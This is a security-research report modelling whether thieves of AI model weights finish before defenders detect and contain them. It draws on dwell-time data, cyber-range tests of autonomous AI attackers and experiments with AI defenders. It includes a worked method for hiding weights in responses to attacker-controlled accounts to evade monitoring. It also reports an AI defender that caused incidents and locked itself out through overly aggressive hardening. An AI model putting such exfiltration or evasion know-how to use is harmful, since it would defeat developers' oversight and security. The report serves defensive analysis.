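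They set the probability of detecting a technique equal to the share of vendors whose products detected it. A step with several techniques received the highest of their probabilities. They then defined three defenders, which differ in the alerts they can use. The weakest recognises only known signs of an attack. A more capable one also acts on specific alerts, and the best also acts on general alerts, which take the most skill to interpret. For two variants of the attack, they multiplied the chances of passing each step unnoticed to get the attacker's chance of reaching Ready in a single attempt.

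| Defender uses | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known signs only | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Also specific alerts | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Also general alerts | 0.20 | 0.06 |

All three defenders have data from the same products, but their ability to interpret alerts makes a very large difference. Outkin and colleagues also point out that the best defender detects 67% of attackers in Ready in variant 1 and 42% in variant 2, yet does worse against variant 1. They conclude that spreading detection across the attack is better than making one step very hard.

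But the table shows only how often the attacker reaches Ready, so detection in Ready cannot affect its figures. If the attacker had to stay in Ready for three more steps at the same detection rates, the attack would succeed 0.7% of the time in variant 1 and 1.1% in variant 2. Strong detection at the end can make up for weak detection earlier, as long as the attacker still has enough steps left to complete.

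Using vendors' results as probabilities creates a larger problem. If nine of twelve products detect a technique, the model gives the defender a new 75% chance of detecting it on every attempt. But a real defender has bought particular products, which may detect the technique nearly every time or almost never. An attacker who gets past them once can probably do so again. Against a quarter of defenders, repeated attempts are therefore much less risky than in the model, and against the rest they are much riskier.

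The tests also measured only detection. Outkin and colleagues had no data on how long an alert takes to reach an analyst, and they describe the times they used as somewhat notional. They did not compare the predicted success rates with real intrusions. The test data therefore make the differences in detection between steps more realistic, but they do not calibrate the model of the whole race.

### CNA's model of cyber combat

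CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, built a simpler model and compared part of it with real intrusions. In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024), two sides break into each other's networks. The model is meant for commanders to try out strategies, so it leaves out the details of networks and weapons.

An intruder's progress is a countdown. The model draws the number of time steps from a Poisson distribution, which gives whole numbers around a chosen mean. In each time step, every defensive tool has a chance of detecting the intruder. If tool i detects an easy target with probability p_i, and w measures how hard the intruder is to detect, the chance that all n tools miss the intruder is

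p_f = (1 − p₁/w)(1 − p₂/w)…(1 − p_n/w).

If the countdown averages m steps and p_f stays constant, the intruder reaches the objective undetected with probability e^(−m(1 − p_f)). With a 1% chance of detection per step and an average of 100 steps, this probability is 0.368. Lohn's formula for fixed stages gives essentially the same result, because a Poisson countdown of this length varies little.

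In the model, detected intruders have to start again with a new weapon. The defender can also watch them for a while before ejecting them. Skilled intruders can pause before moving on to lower their risk of detection. The modellers based these rules on their own judgment, and users choose the numbers.

#### How stealthy an intruder has to be

Spey and Rogozinski conclude that intruders must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them. They assume that an intruder stays hidden for two years on average, while the defender checks once on each of 220 working days a year. The intruder must therefore survive an average of 440 checks, which requires a 99.773% chance of evading each one. If the defender has 5 equally good tools, each can have only a 0.045% chance of detecting the intruder per day. With 100 tools, the limit falls to 0.0023% each.

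The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the gap depends partly on the time step. If the tools checked eight times a day instead of once, each check would need only about an eighth of the chance of detecting the intruder to give the same daily chance. The gap would then look about eight times as large.

The figure also depends on the intrusion lasting two years. A thief who needs only ten days inside the network has an even chance of remaining undetected if each of the five tools has a 1.4% chance of detection per day. That is 30 times the rate the two-year intruder can tolerate, so a fast theft requires far less stealth than a long espionage operation.

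Spey and Rogozinski also compare adding tools with improving existing ones. If a network already has ten equally good tools, adding another helps no more than improving each existing one by 10%. With many tools in place, training the people who use them may be a better investment. The comparison assumes that the tools detect intruders independently and cover the same activities. A new sensor on the only unmonitored route to the weights could help far more than a 10% improvement to every existing tool.

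For the same reason, the intruder in the model gains little by disabling one of many tools. Spey and Rogozinski found that intruders did best by going straight for valuable locations. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to the scoring, since neither side can lose points it has already won.

#### The comparison with recorded intrusions

If every check has the same chance of detecting the intruder, the length of an intrusion follows a geometric distribution, the discrete version of the exponential. The chance that an intruder survives exactly k checks before detection is (1 − p_f)p_f^k, where p_f is the chance that a check misses the intruder. The most likely outcome is therefore detection at the first check, even if the average intrusion is long.

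Spey and Rogozinski compared this pattern with the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. They found about 1,300 intrusions with a recorded time of at least a day between compromise and discovery. People tend to report round numbers, so the pair fitted separate curves to the times recorded in days, weeks, months and years. R² measures how closely each curve matches the data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

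| Unit of time | Records | Fitted chance of remaining undetected for another unit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 203 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Weeks | 113 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Months | 663 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Years | 266 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

They regard this as partial validation of the model. The curves fit reasonably well, but each has its own detection rate. The fitted chance of detection is 25% per day for intrusions recorded in days and 31% per year for those recorded in years. At 25% per day, only about one intrusion in 5,600 would last 30 days, yet three quarters of the records in the table are in months or years.

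Grouping the records by unit of time also groups them by length, which the model should predict. Spey and Rogozinski also shifted each curve to start at the most common value, which was two for weeks and months and one for years. The comparison therefore shows that durations within each group tail off roughly as the model predicts, but it does not support a single constant detection rate for all intrusions.

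The records fit better with a mixture of intruders, some much harder to find than others, or with a detection rate that falls over time. A developer who estimated one average rate from the records would expect too few very short and very long intrusions. The database also omits undetected intrusions. Spey and Rogozinski consider this omission unimportant for their test, which concerns the time to detection, but it matters to a developer estimating how often a theft would succeed.

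## Detection and response times in real intrusions

The public database that Spey and Rogozinski used mixes incidents from many years. Companies that investigate intrusions for clients publish newer figures, usually once a year. Dwell time, which is how long an intruder was present before anyone detected them, is the most useful of these figures for a model of the race because it corresponds to T_D. Figures for response times are much scarcer.

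### Dwell times in 2025

The median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, calculated the median from its own investigations of targeted attacks. Its median had earlier fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek.

Dwell time depends on who notices the intruder. The median was 9 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider, such as the police, told them. Victims made the discovery in 52% of cases and outsiders in 34%. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves. Attackers did so in 44% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

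Detection time depends even more on what the intruder wants. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and so have a legitimate login from their first day. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software, went undetected for 393 days on average. A developer worried about theft by a government should therefore assume about 122 days as a starting point, since 14 days would be far too optimistic.

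### Containment times and attackers' speed

ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that victims took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach in IBM's annual study for 2026. The mean was 258 days when attackers carried the data out on removable media. These figures correspond roughly to T_D + T_R, but IBM counts a breach as contained only once the victim has resolved it and restored service, which may be long after the attacker has lost all access.

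The 247 days and Mandiant's 14 are compatible because the first is a mean, the second is a median, and the two organisations studied different victims. For the same reasons, subtracting one from the other does not give a response time.

Attackers often need much less time. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of two days from the initial compromise to confirmed data theft. The fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups' average "breakout time", from first access to moving onto a second machine, was 29 minutes. This covers only one or two of the stages in a theft of weights. CrowdStrike also reports one intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes of entry.

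If attack and detection were each a single exponential stage, with medians of 2 and 14 days, the attacker would finish first 14 times out of 16. This overstates the attacker's chance of stealing model weights, because Unit 42's two-day median measures the time to steal any data, and a few documents leave a network much faster than terabytes do. The median also excludes intruders who stole nothing.

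### Who the victims are and who is counting

Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025. About 65% of the victims had their headquarters in the United States. In every case, the victim's security team had asked for help, so the data excludes intrusions that teams handled alone. Unit 42 also says that its clients tend to be larger organisations with more mature security, and that it emphasised cases that reveal new trends.

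Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on a much broader set of cases, contributed by police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers as well as Verizon's own investigators. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) dates them from November 2024 to October 2025.

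Each firm's findings on how attackers got in depend heavily on which victims it studies. Attackers exploited software flaws in 32% of Mandiant's cases and 31% of Verizon's, but only 22% of Unit 42's. Unit 42 also attributes 22% of its cases to phishing, while Mandiant attributes 6% to email phishing and 11% to telephone phishing. Since the points of entry differ this much in roughly the same year, the detection times of the firms' clients probably differ as well.

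All of these publishers sell security products or services. Kutscher (2026), who runs the Mandiant business that sells realistic test attacks, recommends them to companies in *M-Trends 2026*. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell software that detects and contains intruders automatically, and fast attackers increase demand for it. Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced the 72 minutes needed in the fastest cases but left out the two-day median. The numbers may well be accurate, but the publishers' commercial interest affects which ones reach the headlines.

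### From a median to a constant rate

The constant-rate formulas need the detection rate λ, and Mandiant publishes a median. At the median m, the probability e^(−λm) that an intruder is still undetected is one half, so

λ = ln 2 / m,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The mean time is 1/λ, or 1.44 times the median. A modeller who mistakes the median for the mean sets the detection rate 44% too high.

The last column below applies these rates to the earlier example, in which the theft has five stages of random length, averaging 2 days each, and the response is instant.

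| Intrusions | Median | Rate per day | Implied mean | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered by the victim | 9 days | 0.077 | 13 days | 0.489 |
| All | 14 days | 0.050 | 20 days | 0.624 |
| Reported by an outsider | 25 days | 0.028 | 36 days | 0.763 |
| Espionage | 122 days | 0.0057 | 176 days | 0.945 |

It would be natural for a developer that relies on its own sensors to pick the top row. This is a mistake, because the 9 days cover only the cases in which the victim noticed first. In the other 48%, the intruder was inside for some time and the victim's sensors failed to reveal it, and the estimate has to include that time. With a constant rate, the right estimate is the number of detections divided by the total time during which a detection could have happened:

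λ = d / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_n).

Here d is the number of intrusions the victim detected, and t₁ to t_n are the dwell times of all n intrusions. If victims detect 52 of 100 intrusions, and the 100 last 20.2 days on average (the mean implied by a 14-day median), there are 52 detections in 2,020 days, or 0.026 per day. The thief then succeeds with probability 0.778, compared with 0.489 in the top row.

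The same reasoning applies to attackers who announce themselves. A ransom note ends the dwell time, but it is not evidence that the defender's sensors work. A modeller should treat such a case as one in which the defender had detected nothing by the time the attacker finished.

Mandiant's figures are also evidence against constant detection rates. Suppose the victim, outsiders and the attacker's own announcement each had a constant chance per day of revealing the intrusion. Their relative chances would then be the same on day 2 as on day 200, so the median time to detection would be 14 days whichever came first. Instead it is 9 days when the victim detects the intrusion first and 25 when outsiders do. Either victims' sensors work best in the first days, or the intruders whom outsiders report are stealthier.

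The median dwell time can also change because the mix of intruders changes, even if defenders do not. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. Suppose they accounted for the same shares of intrusions and had a median dwell time of 122 days, and that each type of intruder was detected at a constant rate. For the overall median in 2025 to be 14 days, the other intruders would need a median of 11.2 days. If espionage had stayed at 8% of intrusions, with the same detection rates, the overall median would have been 12.4 days. The increase in espionage would then explain about half of the rise from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers.

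### Fitting a lognormal to two percentiles

A lognormal distribution has two parameters, so a modeller needs two published numbers. Suppose a share p₁ of the times fall below x₁ and a share p₂ below x₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve with those shares of the area to their left. The standard deviation on the natural-log scale is

σ = (ln x₂ − ln x₁)/(z₂ − z₁),

and the median is x₁e^(−σz₁). If one of the two numbers is already the median, its z is zero.

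Fitting a lognormal to two percentiles can go wrong, as it does with Unit 42's attack times. A quarter of them are below 72 minutes, where z is −0.674, and half are below two days, or 2,880 minutes, so σ = ln(2,880/72)/0.674, or about 5.5. The fitted curve puts 24% of thefts under an hour, close to the 22% that Unit 42 reports, but its mean is about 17,000 years, which is absurd. Both percentiles come from the faster half of the thefts, so the curve's estimates for the slower half rest only on the assumed lognormal shape.

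For dwell times, the second number should come from the intrusions that took longer than the median to detect. Suppose a developer learned that the median is 14 days and that 10% of intrusions go undetected for more than 180 days. Since z is 1.28 at the 90th percentile, σ is ln(180/14)/1.28, or about 2.0, and the mean is 102 days. The following table compares this invented but plausible case with a single constant rate and with the mixture of spies and others, all with a median of 14 days.

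| Time since entry | Still undetected, constant rate | Still undetected, mixture | Still undetected, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.836 |
| 10 days | 0.610 | 0.603 | 0.567 |
| 60 days | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| 180 days | 0.0001 | 0.058 | 0.100 |

The simple conversion is good enough for a theft that takes 10 days or less, because the choice of method hardly matters. The estimates for a six-month theft, however, differ by a factor of several hundred. A published median isn't enough to tell which is right, so a developer who plans to slow thieves to that pace needs data on long intrusions.

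### Intrusions that the figures miss or misdate

Published dwell times leave out the share q of intrusions that nobody ever detects. q is probably largest for state espionage, which is also the case a developer of frontier models most needs to know about.

Growth in the number of intrusions makes detection look faster than it is. Mandiant's sample for 2025 contains intrusions that it investigated in 2025, and when attacks are becoming more common, there are more recent intrusions to find than old ones. If the number of new intrusions grows at rate g, the number discovered today after a dwell time t is proportional to

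e^(−gt) × λe^(−λt) = λe^(−(λ+g)t).

The sample therefore shows a rate of λ + g instead of λ. CrowdStrike reports that activity linked to China rose by 38% in 2025. If all espionage had grown steadily at that pace, a median of 122 days among discovered intrusions would correspond to a true median of about 144 days.

The entry date can also be missing. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and Mandiant points out that this often makes it impossible to determine how a long intrusion began. If the chance of detection is the same each day, a mean dwell time of 393 days implies that about 80% of BRICKSTORM intrusions would last longer than 90 days. Some intruders also erase logs. If investigators date the entry from the oldest surviving trace, the recorded dwell time is only a minimum.

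Dwell time statistics also include detections that came too late to prevent theft. About 40% of Mandiant's cases in 2025 involved data theft, according to SecurityWeek. If a victim detects an intruder on day 14, the dwell time is 14 days whether the files were stolen on day 2 or are still in place. A developer comparing itself with the published median might therefore conclude that it detects intruders quickly, even if it detects every one too late to prevent the theft. To show whether detection came in time, the records would need to include when the thief finished, or note that the thief never did.

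### What the first event cannot show

Almost every formula for the race assumes that the attack time is independent of the detection and response times. Even a perfect record of who finished first in past intrusions can't provide a test of this assumption, as the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*.

Suppose each record gives the time the race ended and whether theft or containment came first. From many such records, an analyst can work out two hazard rates. Among the races still running at time t, h_A(t) is the chance per day that the thief finishes, and h_C(t) is the chance per day that the defender contains the intrusion. Two independent random times with these hazard rates would produce exactly the same pattern of end times and winners as the real data, however strongly the real theft and containment times depend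 on each other. The records therefore cannot show whether the real times are independent.

In a simple example, response is instant, all rates are constant, and two kinds of thief are equally common. Skilled thieves need 2 days on average to finish the theft, and the defender needs 20 days on average to detect them. Clumsy thieves need 20 days on average to finish, and the defender needs 2 days on average to detect them.

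The chance that the race ends is 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.55, per day for both skilled and clumsy thieves, so at any moment half of those remaining are skilled. Averaged over the two kinds, the chance of a finished theft is 0.275 per day, and so is the chance of detection. The records would look exactly like those of identical thieves racing a defender with a constant detection rate of 0.275 per day.

Suppose the developer now slows the copying so that every theft takes exactly 10 days, and detection rates stay the same. The independent model, which fitted the past data perfectly, predicts that e^(−2.75), or 6%, of thieves will finish undetected. The true figure is 31%, the average of e^(−0.5) for skilled thieves and e^(−5) for clumsy ones, so the prediction is too low by a factor of five.

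Separate records for skilled and clumsy thieves would help, but more records of the same type would not. Mandiant's separate median for espionage is a step in that direction. Exercises can do better, because the organiser can let the testers continue after the defender notices them, using a copy of the network or harmless files. The exercise then gives both the time to complete the theft and the time to detection, whichever comes first. Real intrusions sometimes reveal both times too, when a thief finishes and stays until someone notices.

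### Google's study of incident times

A developer that records its own detection and response times will want to know whether they are improving. Davidovič's 2021 simulations at Google show how often comparing averages leads to the wrong conclusion. He used service outage durations published by three internet companies. To simulate buying a tool that shortens every outage by 10%, he repeatedly drew two random groups of outages from a company's record, shortened those in one group by that much and compared the two averages.

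The tool always worked, since the simulation applied the improvement to every outage in the group. Yet the mean outage length did not improve in 38% of the simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The third company's figure was lower largely because it had about 600 outages in a year, compared with 173 and 103 at the other two. At the first company, outages averaged about two and a half hours with a standard deviation of more than five hours, so chance differences between the groups often exceeded the real improvement of 15 minutes.

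Outages differ from intrusions, but an AI developer has far fewer serious intrusions than these companies had outages. Suppose it runs ten realistic exercises a year and its detection times are exponentially distributed. If the true mean falls by 10% from one year to the next, the average of the second year's exercises will still be higher than the first year's about 41% of the time. If the mean halves, this would happen only about 6% of the time. With the longer tails common in real data, both errors would be more frequent.

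A developer would learn more from times that stay consistent under controlled conditions, such as how long it takes to cut a server's outside connection after someone gives the order. That time varies little, so a few trials are enough to measure it.

### Intrusions at AI developers

Public accounts of security incidents at leading AI developers rarely include all the dates needed to model the race. The four cases below are of different kinds, and none of the accounts describes a theft of model weights.

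| Incident | Entry or first theft | Discovery | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Not given |
| OpenAI customer data at Mixpanel | Not given | November 8 or 9, 2025 | Not given |
| Google, AI trade secrets | May 2022 | December 2023 | Late December 2023 |
| Microsoft, company email | Late November 2023 | January 12, 2024 | About January 13, 2024 |

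The New York Times reported the first case in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. A hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. The incident would have been missing from any public dataset for more than a year.

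The second intrusion was at Mixpanel, which analysed the use of OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI said in November 2025 that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on November 9, while Mixpanel says it detected the attack on November 8. The attacker exported names, email addresses and similar data. Because the evidence was on Mixpanel's systems, OpenAI did not learn exactly what the attacker had taken until it received a copy of the affected data on November 25, 16 days after November 9. It then stopped using Mixpanel.

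Google's case involved one of its own engineers, Linwei Ding. According to the US indictment of March 2024, he began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He avoided immediate detection by pasting the files' contents into a notes program on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs. Google became suspicious in December 2023 after a further upload, cut off his access late that month, and only then found the earlier uploads in its records. By then the first theft was 19 months old and the main series had been over for seven months, though a table of dwell times would still count the case as a detection.

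Only Microsoft, which develops its own models and also hosts OpenAI's, gave a date for every step. In a January 2024 filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it said that a group working for Russian intelligence had got into the email accounts of senior managers and security staff. The hackers had entered in late November by guessing the password of an old test account. Microsoft detected them on January 12 and removed their access to the mailboxes on about January 13, so T_D was six or seven weeks and T_R apparently a day. But in March, Microsoft said that the group had been using information from the stolen emails to get into other internal systems and some of its source code. The attackers could still make progress elsewhere after Microsoft closed the mailboxes, so containment took longer than the January filing suggests.

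## Tests of AI attackers on simulated company networks

Records of real intrusions rarely show how long the whole attack took. On a simulated network, known as a cyber range, testers can time an attack from start to finish and repeat it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, described its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026).

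Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak route for the models to find, so there was no set list of stages. The results therefore give a total attack time but no value for N.

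Three OpenAI models attacked the network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

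The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the attack were a single stage with an exponentially distributed duration and a median of 15.4 hours, there would be only a 6% chance that none of the 12 runs finished in under 5 hours and 18 minutes. A sequence of several stages fits better, though 12 runs are too few to show how many stages there are.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold even though they had no passwords. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch it or respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had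 fewer ways in but also less to search.

### Earlier results in 2026

AISI's previous benchmark for company networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to copying data out, on about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours; an earlier estimate was 14 hours. With 10 million tokens allowed per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

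In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would mean that the chance of passing each step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%. A small improvement at every step can therefore double the success rate of the whole attack. The later steps are harder, though, because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

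A model may fail a run only because it ran out of time or tokens. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so some of the steps that stopped models at the smaller budget had only delayed them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If an attacker can keep going, a failed run gives only a minimum for T_A.

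AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated this length, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. The measure concerns how much a model can do, not how long the model takes, so the doubling does not mean that attacks get twice as fast.

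AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another evaluator, Irregular, also found a large jump in performance. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An attack time without a detection time

A test without defenders estimates T_A, but not the thief's chance of winning the race. Suppose a thief needs 15.4 hours and the defender responds instantly on detecting the theft. If detection happened at a constant rate, with the 14-day median that Mandiant found in real intrusions, the thief would finish undetected 97% of the time. If the median were 30 minutes, the thief would almost never finish, and the Zero Energy results are compatible with either median.

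A theft of weights may take longer than the 15.4 hours, a figure that leaves out most of the work of breaking in from outside and any time needed to copy terabytes of data. The models also had no security team to hide from, and a thief who did might work more slowly. But AISI regards its results as a minimum for what the models can do, and a better-equipped attacker might be faster.

Some stages of an attack are already so short that a security team would have little chance to react. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that in 400 attacks on a single vulnerable target, four models typically first tried to exploit it after about 30 seconds. On a network like Zero Energy, where the rest of the attack takes hours, defenders have more time to detect the later stages.

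Low costs also allow more attempts. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. But a defender who detects one attempt can prepare for the next. An attacker can avoid this problem by spreading the attempts over many companies, unless the goal is to steal one particular developer's weights.

### What a faster attacker does to the odds

In the five-stage example, each stage takes an average of 2 days, detection 10 days and response 1 day. The thief succeeds with probability 0.446. The table shows what happens when different parts of the race become ten times as fast.

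| Ten times as fast | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.446 |
| Attack | 0.962 |
| Attack and response | 0.915 |
| Attack and detection | 0.737 |
| Attack, detection and response | 0.446 |

The last row matches the first because multiplying every rate by ten leaves their ratios unchanged, and only the ratios matter. Speeding up detection helps more than speeding up response because detection accounts for 10 of the 11 days of delay. But if response still averages a day, the thief remains far better off than before.

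GPT-6 Astra's median time was 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's. In the example, a thief who became 2.8 times as fast at every stage would succeed with probability 0.776 instead of 0.446. If every stage became ten times as fast, the probability would be 0.962. If only the first four stages sped up tenfold and copying still averaged 2 days because of the limits of the network link, it would be 0.838.

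### Tests with defenders present

Few published tests include an active defender, and the defenders in the experiments below are AI models, not human teams. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for more tests with active defenders. AISI intends to build ranges with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

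In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to find "flags", files that prove an attacker has reached a particular machine. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model developed by Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

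| Machines defended | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On the small network, defending one machine delayed the first flag from 29 minutes to 38 or 53 minutes, depending on the defender. The attacker then got around that machine through another with the same flaw. Defending every machine stopped the attack, but on the larger network the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. A company could not run its business that way, although it might accept briefly disconnecting the servers that hold its weights.

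On a more realistic company network of about 20 machines, a defender using Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. In the five-stage example, slowing the thief this much at every stage would cut the probability of theft from 0.446 to 0.106, even if detection and response did not improve. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 on this network, yet lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. It had failed to change existing passwords and locked itself out.

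*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, reports 20 more attacks. They took place on the same company network and on a network that simulates two organisations in a military exercise. The attacker, again Opus 4.6, imitated five state-backed hacking groups. Defenders had full knowledge of the networks and a 30-minute head start.

| | Company network | Military exercise |
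|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 10 |
| Runs with a recorded detection time | 7 | 6 |
| Median detection time in those runs | 35 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Runs the researchers counted as lost | 10 | 0 |

The fastest detection took 8 minutes, but the attacker in that run went on to take over every machine. In another run, the attacker gained control of the whole company network in 84 minutes without being noticed. Balassone and colleagues conclude that detection time predicted the outcome poorly, and that barriers between parts of the network and changing default passwords mattered more. In this report's terms, the defender often had a short T_D but no response that contained the attack. The experiment did not measure T_R.

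The difference in results between the two networks is weaker evidence about the defenders than it seems, because the military network might have held out even with nobody defending it. The attacker had about five and a half hours. An AI attacker facing no defender had earlier needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the attackers, because they had run out of promising routes and were repeating themselves. But one attacker did break through after the defender's session had ended.

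Detecting a careful thief would probably also take longer than it did in these tests. Balassone and colleagues counted the first alert or log entry as detection, even if the defender had not yet recognised the intrusion. The attackers made little effort to hide, and most gave themselves away by scanning the network or guessing thousands of passwords.

Automated controls can also make an attack harder without anyone responding. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether models could keep their access to a system after breaking in. Turning on the system's built-in controls reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 52 of 128 to 17. Models often treated a blocked action as an ordinary error. These results may not hold for newer models, since the two Astra models solved Zero Energy despite its automated controls, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

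### Whether defenders are speeding up as much

The AI defenders in these experiments worked quickly. On the smaller test networks, alias2-mini finished its initial hardening in 3 to 5 minutes and Opus 4.6 in 4 to 15 minutes. But neither experiment included a human team defending against the same attack, so the results do not show how much time AI saves.

Data from real intrusions do not show detection keeping pace with attackers. The fastest data thefts in Unit 42's cases became about four times as fast in a year, while Mandiant's median dwell time rose slightly. The two firms have different clients, so the comparison is rough.

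AI has helped defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government case study, describes a flaw that would have let an outsider run code on a government system. Fixing such flaws can lengthen T_A or block an attack, but it does not shorten T_D or T_R.

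Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The experiments with AI defenders suggest one reason. Besides the servers that became unreachable, one defender in the later experiment caused five incidents of its own by hardening systems too aggressively. An attacker can tolerate such mistakes on someone else's network, but a company may want a person to approve each drastic step, which lengthens T_R. Martin notes that the attackers' advantage had not yet produced a wave of attacks by September, although software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June.

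## Copying the weights out under outbound limits and monitoring

Copying is the easiest stage of a theft to time because its duration is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which the thief can send data out. In their example, Brown and colleagues assume a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would move it in 48 minutes. But the developer controls the links and can use an outbound limit and close monitoring to make the copying take months or years.

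### How long the copy takes

The attacker in the example already controls a server that runs the model for the public, and can read the unencrypted weights. Data can leave the server only in responses to users, and the developer checks that this traffic looks like ordinary responses. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights in responses to accounts that the attacker controls. The copying time in days is

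T = Mc/(ENs).

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users and that the attacker could impersonate at most 0.2% of them, or 200,000, without arousing suspicion. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and a tenth of those bits can carry hidden data. The attacker can therefore get 600 megabytes out per day, and copying the weights takes 6,000 days. If the attacker first compresses the weights 32-fold, copying them takes 187.5 days.

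If the daily probability of detection, p, is 0.1%, the attacker's chance of copying for T days undetected is (1 − p)^T, which comes to 0.2% without compression and 83% with it. If p is 1%, the chance with compression falls to 15%.

The 0.1% is an assumption that rests on attackers adjusting their activity to keep p low. It implies a mean detection time of 1,000 days. Using Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage would instead put p at about 0.57% and the compressed copy's chance of success at 34%, though Mandiant's figure excludes undetected spies.

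The kind of service matters even more than compression.

| What each user receives per day | Copying time, uncompressed | Copying time, 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
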